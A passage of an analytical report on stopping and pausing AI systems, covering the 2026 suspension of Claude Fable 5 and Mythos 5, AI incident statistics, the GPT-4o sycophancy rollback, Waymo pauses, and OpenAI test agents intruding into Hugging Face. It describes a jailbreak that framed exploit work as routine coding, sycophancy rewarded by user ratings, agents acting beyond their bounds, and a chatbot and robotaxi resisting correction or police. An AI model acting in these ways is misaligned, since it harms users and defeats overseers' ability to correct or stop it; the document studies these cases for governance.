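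Indifference doesn't fully explain why riders didn't press the button. Two people pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on, and research that Perez cites found that at least one bystander intervenes in nine out of ten public conflicts. The riders who tried to help may not have thought of the button, which most people pass every day without using. Others took the staircase alongside and may have assumed that someone else was dealing with the problem.

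We can't tell from one death which explanation is right, and this one made the news because it was so unusual. But it shows that a stop can fail even when it is free, visible and open to everyone.

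## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Factories and hospitals have decades of records on how people use stops, but AI companies have very few such records. The best-documented case of a leading AI model going offline and coming back is Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5 was the public version, with classifiers that sent risky requests to a weaker model.

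At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

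| Date in 2026 | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Release | Everyone | A small group of partners |
| June 12 | Commerce Department's order | None | None |
| June 26 | Exemption for listed organizations | None | Over 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| June 30 | End of the export controls | None | The same organizations |
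| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | Everyone, at first only on Anthropic's own platforms | The same organizations, with talks under way about more |

### The legal basis

Formally, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a license before any export or transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere, but did not order a shutdown (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes such a requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. It had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. But it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

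It isn't clear that the law allows the order. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release, since the department has long classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The order also covered foreigners of every nationality, while one provision the department cited concerns military-intelligence users from a few countries, such as Russia and China.

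The department could reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5, sued on June 23 to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers the export rules, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

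### Was it a false trigger?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. The researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards by presenting security work as routine programming. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, described the jailbreak of Fable 5 as a grave failure that gave users a working "cyber weapon". According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he said the government had warned Anthropic, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. By his account, the government imposed the export controls as a last resort.

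Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and the flaws it revealed were minor and already known. It complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Both accounts of the warning could be true, since officials could have asked Anthropic in conversation for a fix and then sent a letter without those details.

Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report and concluded that the model had done what defenders need it to do every day. The technique didn't unlock the model's most dangerous ability, combining several flaws into a complete attack without human help. Anthropic had asked for her review, so she wasn't fully independent. But about 100 security professionals signed an open letter that asked the government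 to lift the controls and argued that other models could do similar work.

Later tests supported them. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Under the threshold rule, this weakens the case for the suspension, because an attacker who could get the same help from GPT-5.5 would lose very little without Fable 5.

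Anthropic ran those tests and had a stake in the result. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If accurate, that is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account.

The government's best defense is that it may have known more than it disclosed. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, but described no findings. A Chinese group had also reportedly gained access to the model. If that access was the actual reason for the order, tests of the Amazon technique can't show whether the danger was real.

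On the public evidence, the suspension was probably a false trigger, at least as a response to the Amazon report. Someone had got around the safeguards of a very capable model within days of its release, and nobody could know at first whether the same method would unlock more dangerous abilities, so a pause of a few days to find out could have been reasonable. But by the evening of June 12, Anthropic had already compared the findings with what other public models could do, and most of the 19 days went on developing a fix and negotiating.

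### What the suspension cost

Fable 5 had been available for three days before it was suspended, and it stayed offline for about six times as long. Anthropic described it as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", though that may be the number who could use it rather than the number who had tried it.

Most users of the suspended models had a fallback. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's other models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable. Its fast-growing programming product, Claude Code, could run on the older models. People who had relied on those models until June 9 could go back to them, so the suspension disrupted their work much less than losing a tool they had used for years would have.

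The suspension still hurt some customers. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's claim that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. It's surprising that a company could become so dependent on a model in three days, and no court tested the claim because Legion dropped its suit. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

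The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, because its users were protecting important systems and no public model matched it. The security professionals said that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous. Their argument that other models could do similar work somewhat weakens this warning, since defenders could have used those models too. The two claims are consistent only if Mythos 5 gave its trusted users much more than the Amazon technique got out of Fable 5, which seems to be the case.

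No source gives a reliable figure for lost revenue. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic warned that similar orders could follow and seriously harm its reputation, but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports no amount for the suspension. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). That implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or roughly $2.4 billion for 19 average days. The direct loss was probably a small part of that, since only two models were offline and many of their users could switch to others.

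The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to separate the effect of the suspension from everything else. In FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the median forecast for annualized revenue in May 2027 was $93 billion both before and after the order. The order mainly made bad outcomes worse:

- The chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to about 78%.
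- The low-end estimate of the company's market value after the sale fell from $750 billion to $627 billion.
- Once the government lifted the controls, the low-end estimate recovered to about $720 billion.

These are one forecaster's judgments, not measured losses. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected in June, so the feared delay did not happen. But the forecast shows how most of the financial damage from a reversible stop can come from uncertainty about when it will end.

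### A different service after the pause

Anthropic restored the same underlying model on July 1, but with a new classifier, and the service behaved differently.

The classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find flaws in a program, which could come from a defender or an attacker. They also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this the safety margin, and it had made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

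A wide margin catches dangerous requests that look almost innocent. It also limits what someone can gain from a narrow bypass, which may unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic considers the Amazon technique a narrow bypass of this kind. A "universal" bypass that unlocked a whole class of harmful abilities would be far more serious, but nobody had found one for Fable 5 by June 30.

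The new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the weakness and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about this technique but right about the side effect, since the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests.

Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in false positives, so it's impossible to say whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. Suppose 1 in 10,000 coding requests is a real attempt to misuse the technique, and the new classifier diverts an extra 1 in 200 harmless requests. It would divert about 50 harmless requests for each attack it stopped. Each false positive does little harm, but the tradeoff is still a poor one if the attacker can get the same help from another model.

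*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining about tighter restrictions on coding and blocked questions in basic biology. The new classifier may not have caused the biology complaints, because Anthropic designed it for cybersecurity and Fable 5 already had biology safeguards when it launched. Subscribers also objected to usage limits, but there's no evidence that the government asked for those.

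Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, tell officials quickly about significant bypasses, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of these commitments extended work it was already doing with the government. Still, an operator deciding whether to pause should count such concessions among the drawbacks of pausing, since they continue after the service resumes.

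### An order for some users and a switch for all

The order targeted foreign nationals, but Anthropic could comply only by cutting off Americans too, because it could not check the nationality of millions of users in an evening. A developer that wants to be able to suspend access for only some users has to build that ability before an emergency.

Checking everyone's nationality would be expensive and intrusive, and might not have helped much in this case. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control could lock out some researchers needed to fix the problem. The June 26 exemption let those employees work with Mythos 5 again.

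That exemption also shows a more practical way to divide users. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, despite having fewer safeguards, because its customers were known organizations that the government could list. A developer could keep separate switches for individual subscribers, verified businesses and critical users such as hospitals.

A restriction could also apply to an ability instead of a group of people. On June 12, Anthropic could have widened the safety margin to divert nearly all code-repair requests to Opus 4.8 while it investigated. That would have annoyed programmers, but everyone else could have kept using the model. It wouldn't have satisfied an order about nationality. But if Sacks is right that the government first asked for a fix, restricting code repair early might have made the order unnecessary.

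### No agreed conditions for resuming

When Anthropic switched the models off, nobody had said publicly what would allow it to switch them back on. The letter described the danger in too little detail for the company to know which repair would be enough.

Forecasters were very unsure when Fable 5 would return. On June 18, FutureSearch's median date was July 22, with an 80% range from late June 2026 to the end of January 2027. Mowshowitz reports in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that bettors on prediction markets at one point put the chance of a return by July 1 at about 55%. Customers couldn't tell from these forecasts whether to wait a few days or move to a competitor.

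The conditions for restoring access emerged during the negotiations. In a June 26 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" and said that suitable safeguards were in place for the listed organizations. He didn't specify a test that Fable 5 would have to pass, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

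Perez sees the staged return as a rare example of a structured, evidence-based reopening. The sequence was sensible, since known users got access first and the public waited for the new classifier. But the two sides worked out that sequence only after the suspension, so the return could easily have taken much longer.

Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a bypass by how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first two but high on ease of discovery, because it was so simple. That may partly explain the dispute, if officials were judging the bypass by how easily the researchers had got past the safeguards and Anthropic was judging it by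 how little they had gained.

A common scale would help the parties decide when to stop a model, but they also need to agree on when to restart it. For a bypass like this one, they could agree in advance that the model may return once an independent tester confirms that a fix blocks a set share of attempts. They could also require officials to review the suspension every few days until then.

### Why keeping the weights mattered

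Fable 5 came back the day after the government lifted the controls, which was possible only because Anthropic still had the weights. Keeping them also let Anthropic compare Fable 5 with weaker models during the pause and test the new classifier on the model it was meant to protect. Deleting the weights would have destroyed some of the evidence needed to settle the argument. Nobody appears to have proposed deletion in this case, but a rule requiring it after any successful bypass would have caused a large loss to address a minor weakness.

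### Politics and the limits of one case

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. In February the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios that hiring Moussouris had worsened the dispute because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat".

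Anthropic also had a strong reason to settle because it was preparing to go public. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the share sale. A company under less pressure might have fought the order longer, and one with better relations might never have received it. Politics may not explain everything, though, since OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 models that month at the government's request.

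The 19-day suspension is therefore a poor guide to how long the next one would last. The case also can't show how well a pause works against a real danger. No public evidence shows that the suspension prevented an attack, though a prevented attack might have left no trace. Anthropic stopped under a legal order, after reportedly resisting requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, so its compliance is little evidence of whether a company would pause a profitable model on its own.

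## How often harmful AI systems are stopped, and by whom

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the evening the order arrived, but most AI systems that cause harm seem to keep running. Perez studied about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near harms involving AI. In about 80% of the qualifying cases, nothing stopped the system.

### How Perez coded the incidents

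In May 2026 the database held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop his questions and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. For each incident, he gave both models a summary and up to eight press reports, and asked whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system (if anything), and whether someone could have stopped it. Neither model had access to the other's answers.

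Perez finalized these questions before either model processed the 1,400 incidents. He also registered his rules for settling disagreements before applying them to the whole set, though by then he had looked at the disagreements in a sample of 200. The first question excluded 187 incidents, leaving 1,213.

Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already over. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but he coded this as no stop. The rule is hard to apply consistently, since he did count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In borderline cases, he usually assumed a stop had occurred. If he had assumed the opposite, the share without a stop would have been about 86%.

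### Who stopped the other 20%

Someone or something stopped the system in 241 incidents. Companies did so voluntarily in 76 of them, as when Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot within a day in 2016 because it was posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops, including the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off another 34 systems. Automatic cutoffs inside the system, which come closest to the popular idea of a kill switch, accounted for only 32 stops, or 13%.

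The 13% is weak evidence for Perez's conclusion that stopping AI depends more on institutions than on off switches, though the conclusion may be true. An automatic cutoff that works well acts before anyone is hurt, so reporters have nothing to write about, while a court order is public and often newsworthy.

Systems with more autonomy were stopped more often. The rate was 18% for ordinary tools, 23% for systems that help a person decide, and 32% for "agentic" systems such as self-driving cars, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. The difference remained when Perez compared incidents with similar kinds of harm. He can't tell whether people are warier of autonomous machines or the machines are more dangerous. Another possibility is that a robotaxi is easier to stop than a deepfake, because it has a known operator and often a permit that an agency can suspend.

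Only 120 of the incidents involved agentic systems, and most of those caused or nearly caused physical harm. A system evaded or resisted an attempt to stop it in just two of the 1,213 incidents. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025, the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. The database therefore provides very little evidence about AI agents that resist shutdown.

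### Missing authority and missing technology

All 1,213 systems could in principle have been stopped. In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system wasn't stopped, someone had a way to stop it and didn't use it. In the other 632, nobody had put a way to stop it in place, although one was possible.

Perez found that 506 of those 632 cases (80%) lacked the legal or institutional authority to require a stop. His example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. American courts kept using it for years after researchers had documented errors and racial bias. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and withdrawing it. The other 126 cases lacked the necessary technology. A Tesla on Autopilot killed its driver in 2016 because its cameras didn't distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and no legal power could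 have made the car brake for something it hadn't detected.

The balance depends heavily on the kind of harm and system:

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Share missing authority | Share missing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 92% | 8% |
| Harm to society | 90% | 10% |
| Harm from false or damaging information | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 20% | 80% |
| Ordinary tools | 87% | 13% |
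| Systems that assist a human decision | 58% | 42% |
| Agentic systems | 14% | 86% |

The last row is based on 35 incidents. Of the 30 with missing technology, only six involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots.

The overall figure of 80% also depends on one coding rule. Perez told the models to treat deepfakes and similar AI-generated content as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. But he also acknowledged in the instructions that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, which is a technical gap. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases coded as legal gaps. If those 249 counted as technical gaps, legal gaps would make up only about 41% of the 632 cases. The contrast between kinds of harm is still informative, but the results don't firmly establish that stopping AI is mostly a legal problem.

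### How far to trust the numbers

Before Perez settled their disagreements, the two models gave the same answer on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. These percentages flatter the models, because two coders who almost always answer "no stop" will often agree by luck. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

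κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 on what stopped the system. This implies that the models would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance, and that their actual agreement was slightly less than halfway from there to perfect. Kappa for feasibility was lower, at 0.32.

The finding that most systems kept running still holds when the count is limited to the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 82.6% of which had no stop. But two models can make the same mistake. Perez checked 24 cases on which they agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or important, and changed the answer in five.

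The database's sources are a bigger problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that an earlier version relied mainly on news coverage, which often lacks technical detail. The database's editors have tried to add accounts from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one.

Nobody knows how much reporting bias distorts these figures, but a simple calculation shows how much it could matter. The database has 241 incidents with a stop and 972 without, so 20% of recorded incidents were stopped. If the press is half as likely to report an incident that someone stopped as one that nobody stopped, the true share is 33%. If it is a tenth as likely, the true share is 71%. The bias could also run the other way, since a government ban may turn an obscure fault into news. If stopped incidents are twice as likely to be reported, the true share is 11%.

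*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) uses Microsoft's internal records, which don't depend on press coverage. People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The false alarm rate was also higher, at 11.0% against 3.8%, and incidents took about 70% longer to bring under control. Engineers on call favored quick remedies such as rollback. But most of these incidents were slow or failed services, and only 14.5% involved wrong or unusable output, so the study covers routine faults and doesn't show how a company responds when its AI hurts someone.

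### The GPT-4o rollback

Neither source gives a date-by-date account of how a stop happened, but such accounts exist for a few individual cases. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's easiest chance to stop was before the release. Some of its expert testers said the new version's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automatic tests looked good and a small group of users liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

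The user test was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and used the same kind of ratings to judge the test, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to pass. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, its word for this behavior.

The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, two days after the update had reached everyone. ChatGPT stayed available while OpenAI changed the model's instructions and rolled the update back, so nobody had to decide when it was safe to resume service. OpenAI promised to test future updates for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behavior even when the evidence was hard to quantify.

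### Robotaxi suspensions

Self-driving cars are the best place to look for stops with more at stake. Uber suspended its own tests in 2018, and in 2021 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony.ai's permit to test cars without drivers. The 2026 stops at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, are easier to date because companies must report recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

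One of these stops came within a day. On April 20, an empty Waymo car came upon a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road that it couldn't cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A letter from NHTSA (2026) confirms that every affected car had tighter weather limits and updated maps by the end of that day. These were interim measures while Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, and flooding continued to cause trouble. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reports weather-related pauses in three cities in May. In November, Waymo paused service in San Francisco during a storm, but only after several cars had got stuck and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

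Waymo took more than five weeks to suspend freeway driving everywhere after its cars began entering freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one case on April 11 and five on April 19 in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a construction zone. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the cases on April 20, and the company then restricted freeway driving in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars drove into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The Phoenix restriction did little harm to the business, but cars in other cities could still drive into construction zones.

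The wider pause was also fairly mild, since the cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. Waymo said it expected to resume the freeway routes "soon" (Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). Freeway rides began to return on July 29, ten weeks after the pause started, with Phoenix first and other cities to follow (Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026)).

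Despite the fix, three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone in California on November 5, and the next day one tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco highway. On November 11, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets the same day. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. In July, by contrast, Waymo seems to have decided for itself when its software was ready.

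### Detecting the intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face itself stopped OpenAI's test agents, which, according to Fortune (2026), attacked the company from July 9 to July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI system for sorting security alerts detected a pattern among them. The company detected the intrusion early in the week of July 13, and the attack ended that Monday, so it probably stopped the agents within about a day of detecting them.

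Detection was slower. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports that one agent had been in Hugging Face's system for about two and a half days before the main attack. Much of the activity took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that staff had seen some warnings too late.

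The company could remove the intruder without knowing who was responsible. It closed the flaw the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. This was expensive, but the company could be fairly confident that it would work whoever was behind the attack.

During the emergency, Hugging Face tried to use other companies' leading commercial models to help analyze the attack, but their safety filters mistakenly blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The company now advises others to have such a model ready in advance.

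Hugging Face could remove the agents only from its own systems, and only OpenAI could stop the test itself. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. According to OpenAI (2026), its security team had also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two companies made contact. By Perez's account, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days after Hugging Face stopped it. OpenAI announced this on July 21.

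OpenAI then tightened controls on its research computers, which slowed its own work. It also deactivated and encrypted an unreleased model that had taken part, and restricted researchers' access to it. This is a pause, since the company could presumably decrypt the model and run it again, for instance to study what went wrong. It has not said what conditions would have to be met before it did so.

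### Did the cheap stops come earlier?

| Case | From first incident to detection | From detection to stop | Action | What resuming required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 2 days after full release | Hours for new instructions; about 2 days for the rollback | Changed instructions, then restored the earlier version | Nothing for the service; new tests for later updates |
| Waymo and floods, April 2026 | Same day | Same day | Tighter weather limits and new maps | A permanent remedy |
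| Waymo on freeways, April to July 2026 | 9 days | 29 days for all freeways, 1 day after the Bay Area incidents | Restriction in Phoenix, then a pause everywhere | New software and a gradual return |
| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | Not public | 6 days after the first incident | State ban and a wider pause by Waymo | For California, proof to the DMV of an effective fix |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 4 days | Probably within a day | Removed the agents, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials | Clean machines and new credentials |
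| OpenAI's test agents, July 2026 | Traced 4 days after Hugging Face's stop | Not public | Deactivated one model, tightened research controls | No published conditions |

Within a case, the less disruptive step usually came first. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions before it replaced the model, and Waymo restricted service in one city before restricting it in all of them. The new weather limits were Waymo's fastest stop and among its least disruptive.

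That isn't much evidence that people are more willing to use a less disruptive stop. Operators normally try a mild measure before a severe one, and new instructions take less time to install than an old model. Some disruptive stops were also fast. Hugging Face rebuilt its machines within days because it was under attack, and the government forced Fable 5 offline three days after its release. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, even though withholding it would have been the least disruptive stop of all. How serious the danger looked and who it would harm may have mattered as much as how disruptive the stop was.

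We can't tell from the public record whether AI systems are stopped faster when stopping them costs little. A company that pauses a feature for an hour and finds nothing wrong has no reason to announce it, and few reporters would cover it if it did. The inexpensive stops that make the news are therefore more likely to be those that came too late or didn't work, which makes inexpensive stops look slower than they are. On the other hand, companies may be more willing to publish details when they responded quickly. Six cases are too few to tell which bias is larger, and Perez's much bigger sample doesn't help, because he doesn't report how long each stop took or how much it cost.

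A fair test would need a log of every pause at many companies, including trivial and mistaken ones, with the times of the first warning and the stop, and what it took to resume. At least one large company, Microsoft, already collects some of this in its incident records.

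## What AI companies have promised about pausing

OpenAI, Waymo and Hugging Face decided what to stop after something had gone wrong. Several leading AI developers have also promised in advance to pause if a model becomes too dangerous. Anthropic's promise is the best documented. It has become much more conditional since 2023, mainly because a company that pauses alone may lose its lead.

### If-then commitments and coordinated pausing

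Karnofsky explained the idea behind most of these promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. In the one commitment he worked through in detail, the tripwire is a model that can advise people on making weapons of mass destruction. A developer with such a model may deploy it only where determined users would reliably fail to get that advice, and must secure the weights so that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

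A developer that can't meet these conditions should not deploy the model "or even store" it. Taken literally, a ban on storage requires deleting the weights. The same tripwire can therefore lead to a pause or an irreversible stop, depending on which safeguard is missing.

The developer would usually have to act before the model reached the tripwire. Most tests are easier than building a real weapon, so a model that fails them is probably still some way from being dangerous, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. He also thinks such commitments could appeal both to people who expect dangerous models soon, because they would get safeguards soon, and to people who don't, because they would expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

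Karnofsky acknowledged that careful developers might keep their commitments while careless ones rushed ahead. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had proposed a way to address this problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses the relevant work and tells the other developers, who pause similar work. They study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. Public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a law could enforce the scheme, though an agreement among competitors to hold back their products might break antitrust law.

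A false trigger is more disruptive under this scheme, since one mistaken test result could halt five companies instead of one. But none of the five falls behind the others, so each has less reason to resist the pause.

### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The levels were loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely.

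The next major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), kept the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It also covered models already in use. If no temporary substitute for the required safeguards was ready, Anthropic would replace a model whose misuse safeguards fell short and delete one whose weights were poorly protected. A replaced model could return once its safeguards met the standard.

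The company expected to need these steps rarely, and the deletion promise was probably never going to matter much. One temporary substitute was to store the weights on an isolated network, and a developer that can do that has little reason to delete a model that was expensive to train.

This version also had an exception for competition in a footnote. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

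Several smaller revisions made the policy easier to comply with. According to Anthropic (2026), the company had completed one round of tests three days late under its three-month schedule. The 2024 version of the policy extended the interval to six months. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on May 14, no longer required protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders at the third safety level. Eight days later, Anthropic applied that level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

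Anthropic said it changed the three-month testing schedule because it had pushed staff to run tests often instead of improving them. It said it relaxed the security requirement because amateurs were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than from an employee who stole the weights. Both reasons are plausible, and the company also added new capability thresholds during this period. But it relaxed the security requirement just before having to meet it, and outsiders have the most reason to be suspicious of a change made at that point.

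### When Anthropic now has to delay

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3. The company mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others continued, it said, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports a further argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could require very expensive safeguards or a pause.

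That incentive matters most when the evidence is unclear. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would have liked. There's no sign that it was hiding a crossed threshold, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Still, the people judging whether the model had crossed the threshold worked for the company that stood to lose from the response.

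The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the promise to delay applies only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is automating research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment in two situations:

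- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

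Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation the rewrite was meant to address. That situation may also be the most likely one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The condition about careful competitors is also hard to meet. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors, and each independently had a 70% chance of showing that its models were safe, there would be a 24% chance that all four would do so.

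Version 3 of Anthropic's policy is also unusual in that a rival's progress can end a delay even if the model is as dangerous as it was at the start. By contrast, stock exchanges reopen after a set time, and Anthropic's 2024 policy let a withdrawn model return when the safeguards were good enough.

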